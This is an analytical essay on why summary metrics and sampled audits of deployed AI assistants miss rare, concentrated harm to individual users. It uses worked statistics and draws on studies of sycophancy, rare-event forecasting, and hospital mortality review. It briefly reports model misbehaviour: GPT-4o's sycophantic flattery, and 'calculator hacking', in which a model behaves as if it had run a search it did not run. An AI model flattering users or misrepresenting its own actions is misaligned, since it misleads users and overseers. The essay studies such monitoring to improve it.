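# Why aggregate health reviews of deployed AI systems miss harms to individuals

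## Summary figures, individual cases and how an average hides harm

An aggregate health review is a periodic check of a deployed AI system that relies on summary figures over all its users or outputs. Engineers use "health" to mean a system's working order, not anyone's medical condition. Many operators add metric-level monitoring, which tracks such figures continuously and triggers an alarm when one crosses a threshold. In case-level review, a person or a model examines one record, conversation, decision or complaint in full. The choice between these approaches matters most for concentrated harm, which is serious harm that falls repeatedly or severely on a few people and so barely moves an average.

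*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, divides the monitoring of released AI systems into six categories. A health review falls mostly under functionality, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. A system can work as intended for nearly everyone and still seriously harm someone. Practitioners at NIST's 2025 workshops also complained that it was often unclear what to monitor.

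### What each kind of review looks at

An error rate is the share of requests that fail. Satisfaction scores often come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an A/B comparison, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their figures with those of users on the old one. A prevalence estimate is the share of sampled conversations in which human or machine graders find a given problem. Operators also count complaints, but they need to know the number of uses or people exposed to turn that count into a rate.

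OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined such figures to decide whether to release a new model in ChatGPT. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and separate tests covered safety. An A/B test then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Internal experts also talked to each new model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". These checks come closest to case-level review, but the experts were reading their own conversations with the model, in which no user was harmed.

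A case-level reviewer reads what one person asked, what the system did and what happened as a result, then tries to explain the harm and work out whether a different response would have prevented it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used this approach to identify six mechanisms of harm from reports in the AI Incident Database. Error rates would not have revealed these mechanisms.

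Reading individual cases is slow, and privacy rules restrict it. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a postmortem in September 2025 after three bugs degraded Claude's answers. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that internal controls limit how and when engineers can open users' conversations. These controls protected users but also kept engineers from reading the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

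In practice, aggregate and case-level reviews share many methods. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen and grade 1.5 million Claude conversations, one at a time, for signs that an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Much of what they published, though, consists of rates. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The approaches differ in what the organisation does after the grading. If it keeps only the count, it can estimate how common a problem is but can no longer see what happened to any individual user.

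### An invented example

Suppose one million people each have 20 conversations a week with an assistant, and 1% of those 20 million conversations, or 200,000, fail in ordinary ways. Then a new fault ruins every conversation for 50 people. About ten of their 1,000 weekly conversations would have failed anyway, so the fault adds about 990 failures and raises the overall failure rate from 1% to about 1.005%.

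The operator never sees that true rate. It has an estimate from 10,000 graded conversations, drawn by chance each week, and the standard error of the estimate (the typical distance from the truth that comes from the luck of the draw) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1 percentage points. That is twenty times the change. To bring the standard error down to the size of the change, the operator would have to grade about four million conversations a week, a fifth of all traffic. The odds that the sample of 10,000 contains even one of the ruined conversations are below even, and if it did, that conversation would sit among roughly a hundred ordinary failures with nothing to mark it out.

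More grading would not fully solve this, because the overall failure rate does not depend on how failures are distributed among people. The 990 extra failures raised the rate for 50 people from 1% to 100%, but the overall rate would be the same if those failures had fallen on 990 different people, one each.

### Four ways a summary misses harm

Dilution in a large total is what happens to the 50. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum,

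$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of traffic that comes from group $k$ and $R_k$ is that group's failure rate. For the 50 people, $R_k$ is as bad as it can be, but $\alpha_k$ is one in 20,000. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the familiar case of speech recognisers with high overall accuracy and systematically high error on minority accents.

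The average usually weights people by how many requests they make, so it dilutes harm to light users more. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's office applications, where the most active users make about 1,000 times as many requests as the least active and so count about 1,000 times as much in the success rate. If the 50 people held one conversation a week instead of 20, the same fault would ruin everything they did with the assistant but add at most 0.00025 points to the failure rate.

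Dilution is most complete when benefits to other people offset the harm within the same total, so that the average does not move at all. The "fraction negatively affected", as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) defines it, is the probability that a change worsens an individual's outcome. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that this fraction can be sizeable when the average effect is zero, and that even an experiment can only put bounds on it. Nobody observes the same conversation under both the old version and the new one. When the outcome is simply success or failure, the plainest bounds are

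$$\max(0,\; p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \text{fraction harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_{\text{new}},\; 1 - p_{\text{old}}),$$

with $p$ for the failure rate. Suppose an A/B test ends in a tie at 1%. The new version may have harmed no conversation at all, or it may have rescued every conversation that used to fail and broken 200,000 others a week. (Data on users' characteristics can narrow the bounds.)

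A summary also misses harm when nobody measures the relevant outcome. A user whose delusion the assistant has just endorsed may well press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs-up rates were above the baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and also where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The rate fell well below the baseline only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often came with regret. Satisfaction scores can therefore be higher when users are harmed without noticing it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) before its April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o. In the invented example, if the fault is warm, confident, bad advice, the operator's logs may show 1,000 extra successes. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on named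 the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as an obstacle here.

Some harmed people drop out of the data. People who have died or been locked out of an account by a faulty fraud check give no further ratings. Hauer and colleagues note that users who give up during an outage stop sending requests, so the outage looks smaller than it was. If the 50 people quit after a week, the failure rate returns to 1% and the chart appears to show a recovery. Retraining can make the loss permanent. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that start out equal in size and almost equally well served. Users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, and the operator retrains the model on those who remain. Chance leaves one group slightly smaller, the next model fits it slightly worse, and after 500 rounds the data contain almost nobody from that group. Practitioners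 at the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore survey pop-ups and unhappy users to answer them, which would also bias the data.

Finally, a review that counts individual messages or decisions may miss harm that builds up in one person over time. A user could come to hold a false belief over forty mildly flattering conversations, each of which could pass inspection. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated small distortions compound in this way, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not observe it. Technical faults can also affect the same people repeatedly. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, about 30% of the people using its programming tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Because the routing was "sticky", their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server.

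A measure based on users' experience helps with some of this. Hauer and colleagues replaced the success rate with "user-uptime", which counts the time between two of a user's requests as uptime if the earlier request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. It leaves out long gaps and adds up the rest over all users. They also calculated it over time windows of many lengths to distinguish short, frequent failures from long, rare ones. Ten seconds of failure every hour and six hours of failure once a quarter add up to the same downtime, but only the second stops people working for most of a day.

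User-uptime is still an average, so 50 people in a million would barely change it either. It is more useful to look at how failures are distributed across people. If ordinary failures were independent, only one or two people in the million would have five or more failed conversations in a week by chance, so 50 people whose 20 conversations all failed would stand out. Real failures cluster, so the list of people with five or more would be longer, but still short enough for someone to read. This works only if the operator's logs record whether each conversation failed, so the problem of unmeasured outcomes remains.

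### What figures do better

Nobody can tell from one terrible conversation whether it is one of 50 or one of 50,000, or whether last month was worse. A collection of cases can also mislead, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows in its case study on conversational AI and self-harm. Estimated incidents rose from one period to the next, but use rose considerably faster, so harm per use fell. Incident files alone could not have shown whether incidents rose because the product had become more dangerous or because people used it more. Total harm still grew, and a regulator might reasonably care more about that.

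Reviewers also need summary figures to make comparisons and detect trends. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1% in software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, but nobody could have detected the increase from a single transcript.

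Some harm is spread so thinly that it may not be observable in any individual, a problem Rao and colleagues raise about incident reporting. One example is a small loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how the company added an instruction to keep answers short and saw no decline in several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop, which is too small for a programmer to notice in an afternoon's work.

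Even a system based entirely on individual complaints can fail if it handles each one separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that they know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the complaint database, although academics who analysed the complaints together found problematic trends.

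### Breaking the figures down by subgroup

The usual remedy for dilution is to compute the same figures separately for subgroups, which works when the harmed people share a recorded trait. Dai and colleagues describe how doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination and at first thought it was a problem across all patients. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US database of adverse events after vaccination, suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men. The reports included demographic information, and Dai and colleagues argue that an early breakdown by subgroup would have confirmed the affected group sooner.

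Software faults often affect groups that nobody thinks to examine separately. One of the Claude Code bugs that Anthropic described affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, after which the model kept losing its earlier reasoning. Breaking down the results by age, country or subscription type would not have helped find it. Two other changes affected different portions of traffic on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and at first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

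In the invented example, suppose the 50 people all use the same rare screen reader, which has 500 users. If the operator records screen readers and logs every failure, that group's failure rate rises from 1% to about 11%, which is easy to notice. If the operator relies on its 10,000 graded conversations, only about five a week come from those 500 people, too few to show anything reliable. If the 50 people instead share a recent bereavement, the operator has no data field to group them by.

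Hashimoto and colleagues observe that an operator without group labels cannot directly measure how badly the worst-served group fares. They instead assume a minimum size for the group and calculate how bad things could be for any group at least that large. This worst-case bound is informative for sizeable minorities, but not for 50 people in a million. The 200,000 ordinary failures could already fill a group of 1,000 conversations many times over, so the bound is 100% both before and after the fault.

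## How many cases must be read to find a rare harm

The operator in the invented example could have people read conversations instead of relying on the failure rate. If it picks the conversations at random from all traffic, this is a random audit, and the operator can use basic probability to calculate how many it has to read.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose a share $p$ of all conversations is harmful. One conversation picked by chance is then harmless with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent picks are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Otherwise the audit contains at least one harmful conversation, so

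$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

People easily mistake $np$, the expected number of harmful conversations in the sample, for the chance of finding one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each query will average one a day if it answers a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

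In the invented example, the fault causes harm in 1,000 of 20 million weekly conversations, so the probability $p$ that a randomly chosen conversation is harmful is 1 in 20,000. An audit of 10,000 conversations would include 0.5 harmful ones on average, and the chance of finding at least one is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator must read $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, or about 60,000 conversations. At five minutes each, reading them would take 125 full-time reviewers a week.

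The formula does not include the amount of traffic. With ten times as many users, the operator still needs to read 60,000 conversations if the same share goes wrong. But if the fault still affects only 50 people, $p$ falls to a tenth of its value and the operator needs to read 600,000.

These figures give only the chance that the sample contains a harmful conversation. A reviewer still has to recognise it among the hundred or so ordinary failures in every 10,000 conversations. A reviewer who recognises it half the time effectively halves $p$, so the chance of finding a case drops from 39% to 22%, and the number of conversations needed rises from 60,000 to 120,000. A single case may also fail to convince the team. If the team acts only after seeing three cases of the same kind, it needs about 126,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing that many. If it waits for ten, it needs about 314,000.

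### When the audit finds nothing

In 61% of weeks the audit of 10,000 comes back clean. To see what a clean result is worth, ask how high the harm rate could be before such luck would have a probability below 5%. The limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit of 0.03% when all 10,000 conversations in an audit are clean. At 20 million conversations a week, that is 6,000 cases. The true number is 1,000, so the audit cannot exclude a fault six times as common as the real one.

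The rule comes from a 1983 paper on medical statistics by J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Louis had published on the same problem in 1981. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented "Hanley's simple formula" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, it gives an upper limit on the risk of 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact calculation. With 10 patients, the figures are 30% and 26%.

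*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a case closer to the operator's position. A hospital short of heart monitors moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to ordinary beds. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest. The rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 3%, and a hospital might well not accept 3 cardiac arrests per 100 patients in unmonitored beds.

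The rule of three gives an upper limit on the underlying rate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* corrects the belief that three is also a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in the next sample of the same size. If the true rate were exactly 3 in 10,000, there would be about a 35% chance that the next 10,000 conversations would include more than three harmful ones.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a Bayesian objection to the 3/n rule, warning that limits chosen for caution can mislead in later calculations. Suppose reviewers look for twenty kinds of harm and find none. An operator that adds up twenty limits of 0.03% gets 0.6%, or 120,000 harmful conversations a week. But because the sample contained none of the twenty harms, applying the rule once to all of them together gives 0.03%. The paper recommends starting from what is already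 known about the rate, such as last month's audit, and then updating on the clean sample. This uses more of the evidence, but it also lets an operator with a product to defend start from an overly favorable estimate, which the 3/n rule does not.

The limit is looser when nobody knows in advance which harm to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 might have brought into ChatGPT. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A kind has to average about 20 appearances before its chance of appearing fewer than ten times falls to 0.5%, so the limit rises from 3/n to roughly 20/n.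 With some 700,000 sampled replies, the limit was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000.

The hypothetical fault would appear about 35 times in a sample of 700,000, above the threshold of ten, provided that it was visible in a single reply. The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses something that occurs ten times in a sample of that size. Williams and colleagues support this assumption with one known success, which involved a fairly common behaviour.

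### Reading whole histories

When harm builds up over many conversations, reviewers need to read a person's whole history to find it. If 50 people in a million are harmed, the rate is again 1 in 20,000, so the operator needs to read 60,000 full histories for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. One week of those histories contains 1.2 million conversations. Randomly sampled single conversations can't replace full histories, because a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 in 400 chance of including two conversations from the same harmed person.

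Reading full histories is inefficient, though, when each conversation shows the harm by itself. An operator that reads all 20 conversations from each of 500 people has only a 2.5% chance of finding one of the 50, compared with 39% if it reads 10,000 conversations drawn from all traffic. If the first conversation in a history doesn't show the fault, the other 19 won't either, so the reviewer learns nothing more about it by reading them.

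Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Take $m$ conversations from one person, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The variance would be $\sigma^2/m$ if the conversations were independent, so the factor in brackets, the design effect, is how many times larger clustering makes it. For the invented fault, $\rho$ is 1 because the fault ruins either all of a person's conversations or none. The design effect is then $1 + 19 = 20$, so the 10,000 conversations give as much information as 500 independent ones.

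Ordinary failures cluster less. If their correlation is 0.1, a guess for illustration, the design effect is 2.9. This raises the standard error of the 1% failure rate from 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points, so an operator that ignores the clustering will mistake some random fluctuations for real changes.

### Reading what a classifier flags

A trigger-based audit starts from a warning sign, here a classifier's flag. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the truly harmful conversations, and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, meaning that it also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. In the invented week it flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful, is

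$$\frac{800}{100{,}800} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The classifier is useful even though more than 99% of its flags are false, because harm is about 160 times as common in flagged conversations (0.8%) as in all traffic. A reviewer who reads 1,000 flagged conversations can expect to find about eight harmful ones, and the chance of finding at least one is above 99.9%. For 1,000 conversations drawn at random from all traffic, that chance is 5%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 380 flagged conversations or 60,000 random ones.

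Precision depends much more on the false alarm rate than on sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 1%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 1.6%. *The First Positive* gives a more extreme medical example, a test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Raising the test's false positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts the share of positives that are real from 100% to 4.9%. Lowering the sensitivity from 100% to 90% as well cuts it to 4.5%.

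An operator has the same problem measuring its classifier's false alarm rate. If it tests the classifier on 600 harmless conversations and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three, which would produce the 100,000 false flags a week assumed here.

The 80% sensitivity is the more doubtful number, since an operator can measure sensitivity only on kinds of harm it already knows about. The training data for a classifier that detects threats and explicit content may not have included bad advice given warmly and confidently. The table shows the effect of lowering the sensitivity to this harm while keeping the false alarm rate at 0.5%.

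| Sensitivity to this harm | Harmful conversations among about 100,000 flagged | Chance that 1,000 flagged conversations include one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 800 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1% |

The flags are well worth having even if the classifier flags only 10% of harmful conversations. At 0.5%, it flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate, so reading flagged conversations is no better than reading a random sample. Below that, flagged conversations are less likely to be harmful than randomly chosen ones. The operator cannot tell from the flagged conversations which row of the table applies, because finding no harm in them may mean that there is none or that the classifier fails to detect it.

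The clustering that makes a random sample of histories unreliable can help if the operator adds up the flags for each person. Suppose the classifier catches only 20% of the harmful conversations. About 40 of the 50 people would have three or more flags in the week, as would roughly 130 of the other 999,950 if false alarms were independent. The real list would be longer because false alarms also cluster. For example, someone who writes crime fiction may set off the classifier every evening. Even so, the list would be a far better place to look than the full set of flags.

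### Getting a rate out of an unequal sample

Flagged conversations alone cannot give the rate of harm in all traffic, because they leave out whatever the classifier missed. To estimate that rate, the operator can use stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the operator reads 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations. Each flagged conversation had about a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and each unflagged one about 1 in 3,980.

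To estimate the total number of harmful conversations, the operator counts each one it finds as $1/\pi$ conversations, where $\pi$ is the chance that the sample would include it:

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{\text{harmful, found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

A harmful conversation that is selected with probability $\pi$ adds $1/\pi$ to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The estimated number of harmful conversations is therefore right on average, whatever the quality of the classifier, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected. A purely trigger-based audit breaks this condition because it never selects conversations that don't set off a trigger.

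The weekly estimate is right on average, at 1,000, but it is rarely close to that in any single week. Reviewers typically find about 40 harmful conversations among the flagged ones, which represent 800, and none among the unflagged. In about one week in twenty, they find one harmful conversation among the unflagged, which counts for 3,980 and raises the estimate to around 4,800. The standard error is about 900, compared with 1,400 for a simple random sample of 10,000. Using flags therefore makes the estimate only modestly more precise, though it raises the chance of finding at least one case from 39% to near certainty.

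Unequal weights also make estimates less precise for problems the flags do not predict. For such problems, the 10,000 readings provide about as much information as 5,050 random ones, a number statisticians call the effective sample size.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Instead of two strata, it gives each item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

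$$w = C \times (s + \epsilon),$$

where $C$ is the number of views, $s$ a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and $\epsilon$ a small constant that keeps every item in play. New items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. The score affects only which items the system samples, and the weights then undo that effect, so a score that goes stale tends to widen the confidence interval without biasing the rate. Dobi and colleagues also found that this prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

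A language model labels the sampled items, and weighting cannot correct its mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about one false detection for every real one. The hypothetical harm is twenty times rarer, occurring in 1 in 20,000 conversations. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the same labeller would wrongly flag about ten harmless ones and correctly flag, on average, 0.5 harmful ones.

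There is a standard correction. If the labeller has recall $r$ (its sensitivity) and false positive rate $f$, and reports a rate $\theta_L$, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}.$$

Correcting for false positives works only if the operator knows the false positive rate $f$ much more precisely than the harm rate it is trying to measure. If the harm rate is 1 in 20,000, reducing the standard error of $f$ to half that rate would require human labels on about 1.6 million harmless conversations. When a harm is this rare, someone has to read the cases to find out whether the measured rate is meaningful. When a rate suddenly rises, Pinterest takes a more practical approach and relabels the same items, then sends the positives that most influence the estimate to human experts, who decide whether the rise is real.

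### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

Weighting works only if the sample contains at least a few harmful cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast behaviour that has not appeared in testing. Because a language model's answers to the same query vary, they use the query's "elicitation probability", which is the share of answers that show the behaviour in question. This probability may be 1 in 10,000 for a query that looks safe when tried once, so measuring it reveals near misses that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

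If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the random-audit formula with a different $p$ for every query. A few queries with large values often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the largest value grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at the top end the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall on a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

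To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on the straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top query in 100,000, even though the model looked safe in 1,000 tests.

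The main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

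A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention before release. The assumption that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones is harder to accept, because attackers adapt and users find new uses for the model. Ten points are also few for fitting a line, and the forecasts vary with the test set. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but the gap between tests and deployment can be far larger.

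The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from, and the fault in the invented example produces none. If a test set happens to exclude the 50 people, it contains no trace of the fault. Forecasts of this kind suit a known behaviour that has a low probability of appearing in each of many queries, but they are little use for a bug that affects a particular group of accounts.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers, then sample answers from that copy. They weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. This is importance sampling, and the weights serve the same purpose as $1/\pi$ in a stratified audit. The method matched brute-force estimates with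 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough for a probability around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also show that testing a single answer to each request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five small models 313 plainly harmful requests, without tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.15% with the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A forecast from one fixed list of phrasings could therefore underestimate the risk by many orders of magnitude. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried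 it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman and colleagues adapt techniques that physicists and chemists use to study improbable states of matter. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They split a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. They study only a simple event, in which a tiny model with one, two or four layers picks a particular next word or word fragment.

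Some of the older estimators Parulekar and Liu tested returned zero for the rarest events, so an analyst learns no more from them than from an audit that found no harm. Another tended to guess too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the estimator that guesses high could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The second scoring is probably the right one for an operator worried about severe harm to a few people.

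Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of model misbehaviour using about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For each forecast, they cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations.

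The rates were in the range of the invented example. Under GPT-5.4, the graders found disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 5.5. For extremist content, the forecast was 1.3 and the observed rate was 4.6. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error that Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by half or more, which are the changes operators most need to know about.

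Sample size limits this method too. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it, but add that old conversations may never trigger a failure caused by something only the new model can do.

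## Hospital death rates compared with the reading of patients' records

Hospitals have tracked death rates and reviewed individual patients' records for decades, so researchers have been able to compare the two methods. Deaths should suit a summary figure well, because hospitals record nearly all of them and nobody disputes whether a patient died.

The plain share of patients who die reveals little about care, since some hospitals treat older and sicker people than others. Analysts correct for this with the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). They estimate each patient's risk of dying from national data on patients of similar age, diagnosis and general health, and add up the risks to get the number of deaths to expect:

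$$\text{HSMR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_i r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the estimated risk of patient $i$. A ratio of 100 means as many deaths as expected, and 127 means 27% more.

Observed deaths are simply counted, but the number of expected deaths depends on the model. Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust (a National Health Service organisation that runs one or more hospitals), had about 878 deaths in the financial year 2005/06. Different versions of the calculation gave 699, 707 and 749 expected deaths, which made the ratios 126, 124 and 117. The expected number also falls if the clerks who code diagnoses leave out patients' other illnesses, because the patients then look healthier than they were.

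### Reading 3,400 deaths

In a structured record review, a doctor reads the notes of one patient's stay and uses a standard form to judge whether a problem in care contributed to the death and, if so, how likely the patient would have been to survive without it. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, used such reviews to test the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). The health service had recently picked 14 trusts for inspection because of their high mortality ratios, and the inspectors had asked for a study of whether such ratios are related to avoidable deaths.

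The study covered 34 English trusts from across the range of ratios, with 100 randomly chosen deaths from each. The 67 reviewers were experienced doctors who reviewed deaths only at trusts they had no connection with. They rated avoidability on a six-point scale, and Hogan and colleagues counted a death as avoidable if the reviewer put the chance above 50%. They counted 123 of the 3,400 deaths as avoidable, or 3.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 4.3%). Reviewers rated only four deaths definitely avoidable.

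The share of avoidable deaths was hardly any higher in trusts with high hospital standardised mortality ratios (HSMRs). A trust with an HSMR of 115 would have a share 0.3 percentage points higher than a trust at 105, and the 95% interval, from −0.2 to 0.7, includes zero. A second official ratio, which counts deaths somewhat differently, gave the same 0.3-point difference.

The 0.7-point difference is much smaller than it would be if all the extra deaths at the trust with a ratio of 115 were avoidable. For every 100 expected deaths, the trust at 105 has about 3.8 avoidable ones (3.6% of 105). With 10 more, the other trust would have 13.8 out of 115, or 12%, a difference of more than 8 points. Reviewers may overlook some avoidable deaths, but they would have to overlook nearly nine in ten to shrink that difference to 0.7. So most of the variation in the ratio probably comes from other things,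 such as how ill the patients were, how thoroughly clerks coded their illnesses, and whether dying people in the area had anywhere to go except a hospital.

A real change in avoidable deaths is also hard to detect from the ratio. In a hospital with 1,000 expected deaths a year, 36 of them avoidable, the HSMR would rise only from 100 to 103.6 if worse care doubled the avoidable deaths to 72. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number of deaths by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), which changes the ratio by 3.2 points. Even if the expected number of deaths were exactly right, the hospital would not stand out under the usual 95% limits until its ratio passed about 106, by which time avoidable deaths would have nearly tripled.

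Hogan and colleagues conclude that a measure based on all deaths is unlikely to reflect a hospital's quality. They would use mortality ratios only for conditions that kill a large share of patients and have good clinical data, where poor care is more likely to affect the ratio.

### How far reviewers agree

The 3.6% rests on the opinions of doctors, and doctors disagree. A second reviewer independently read 486 of the records, and the agreement on whether a death was avoidable came to a kappa of 0.45. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

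$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of verdicts at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

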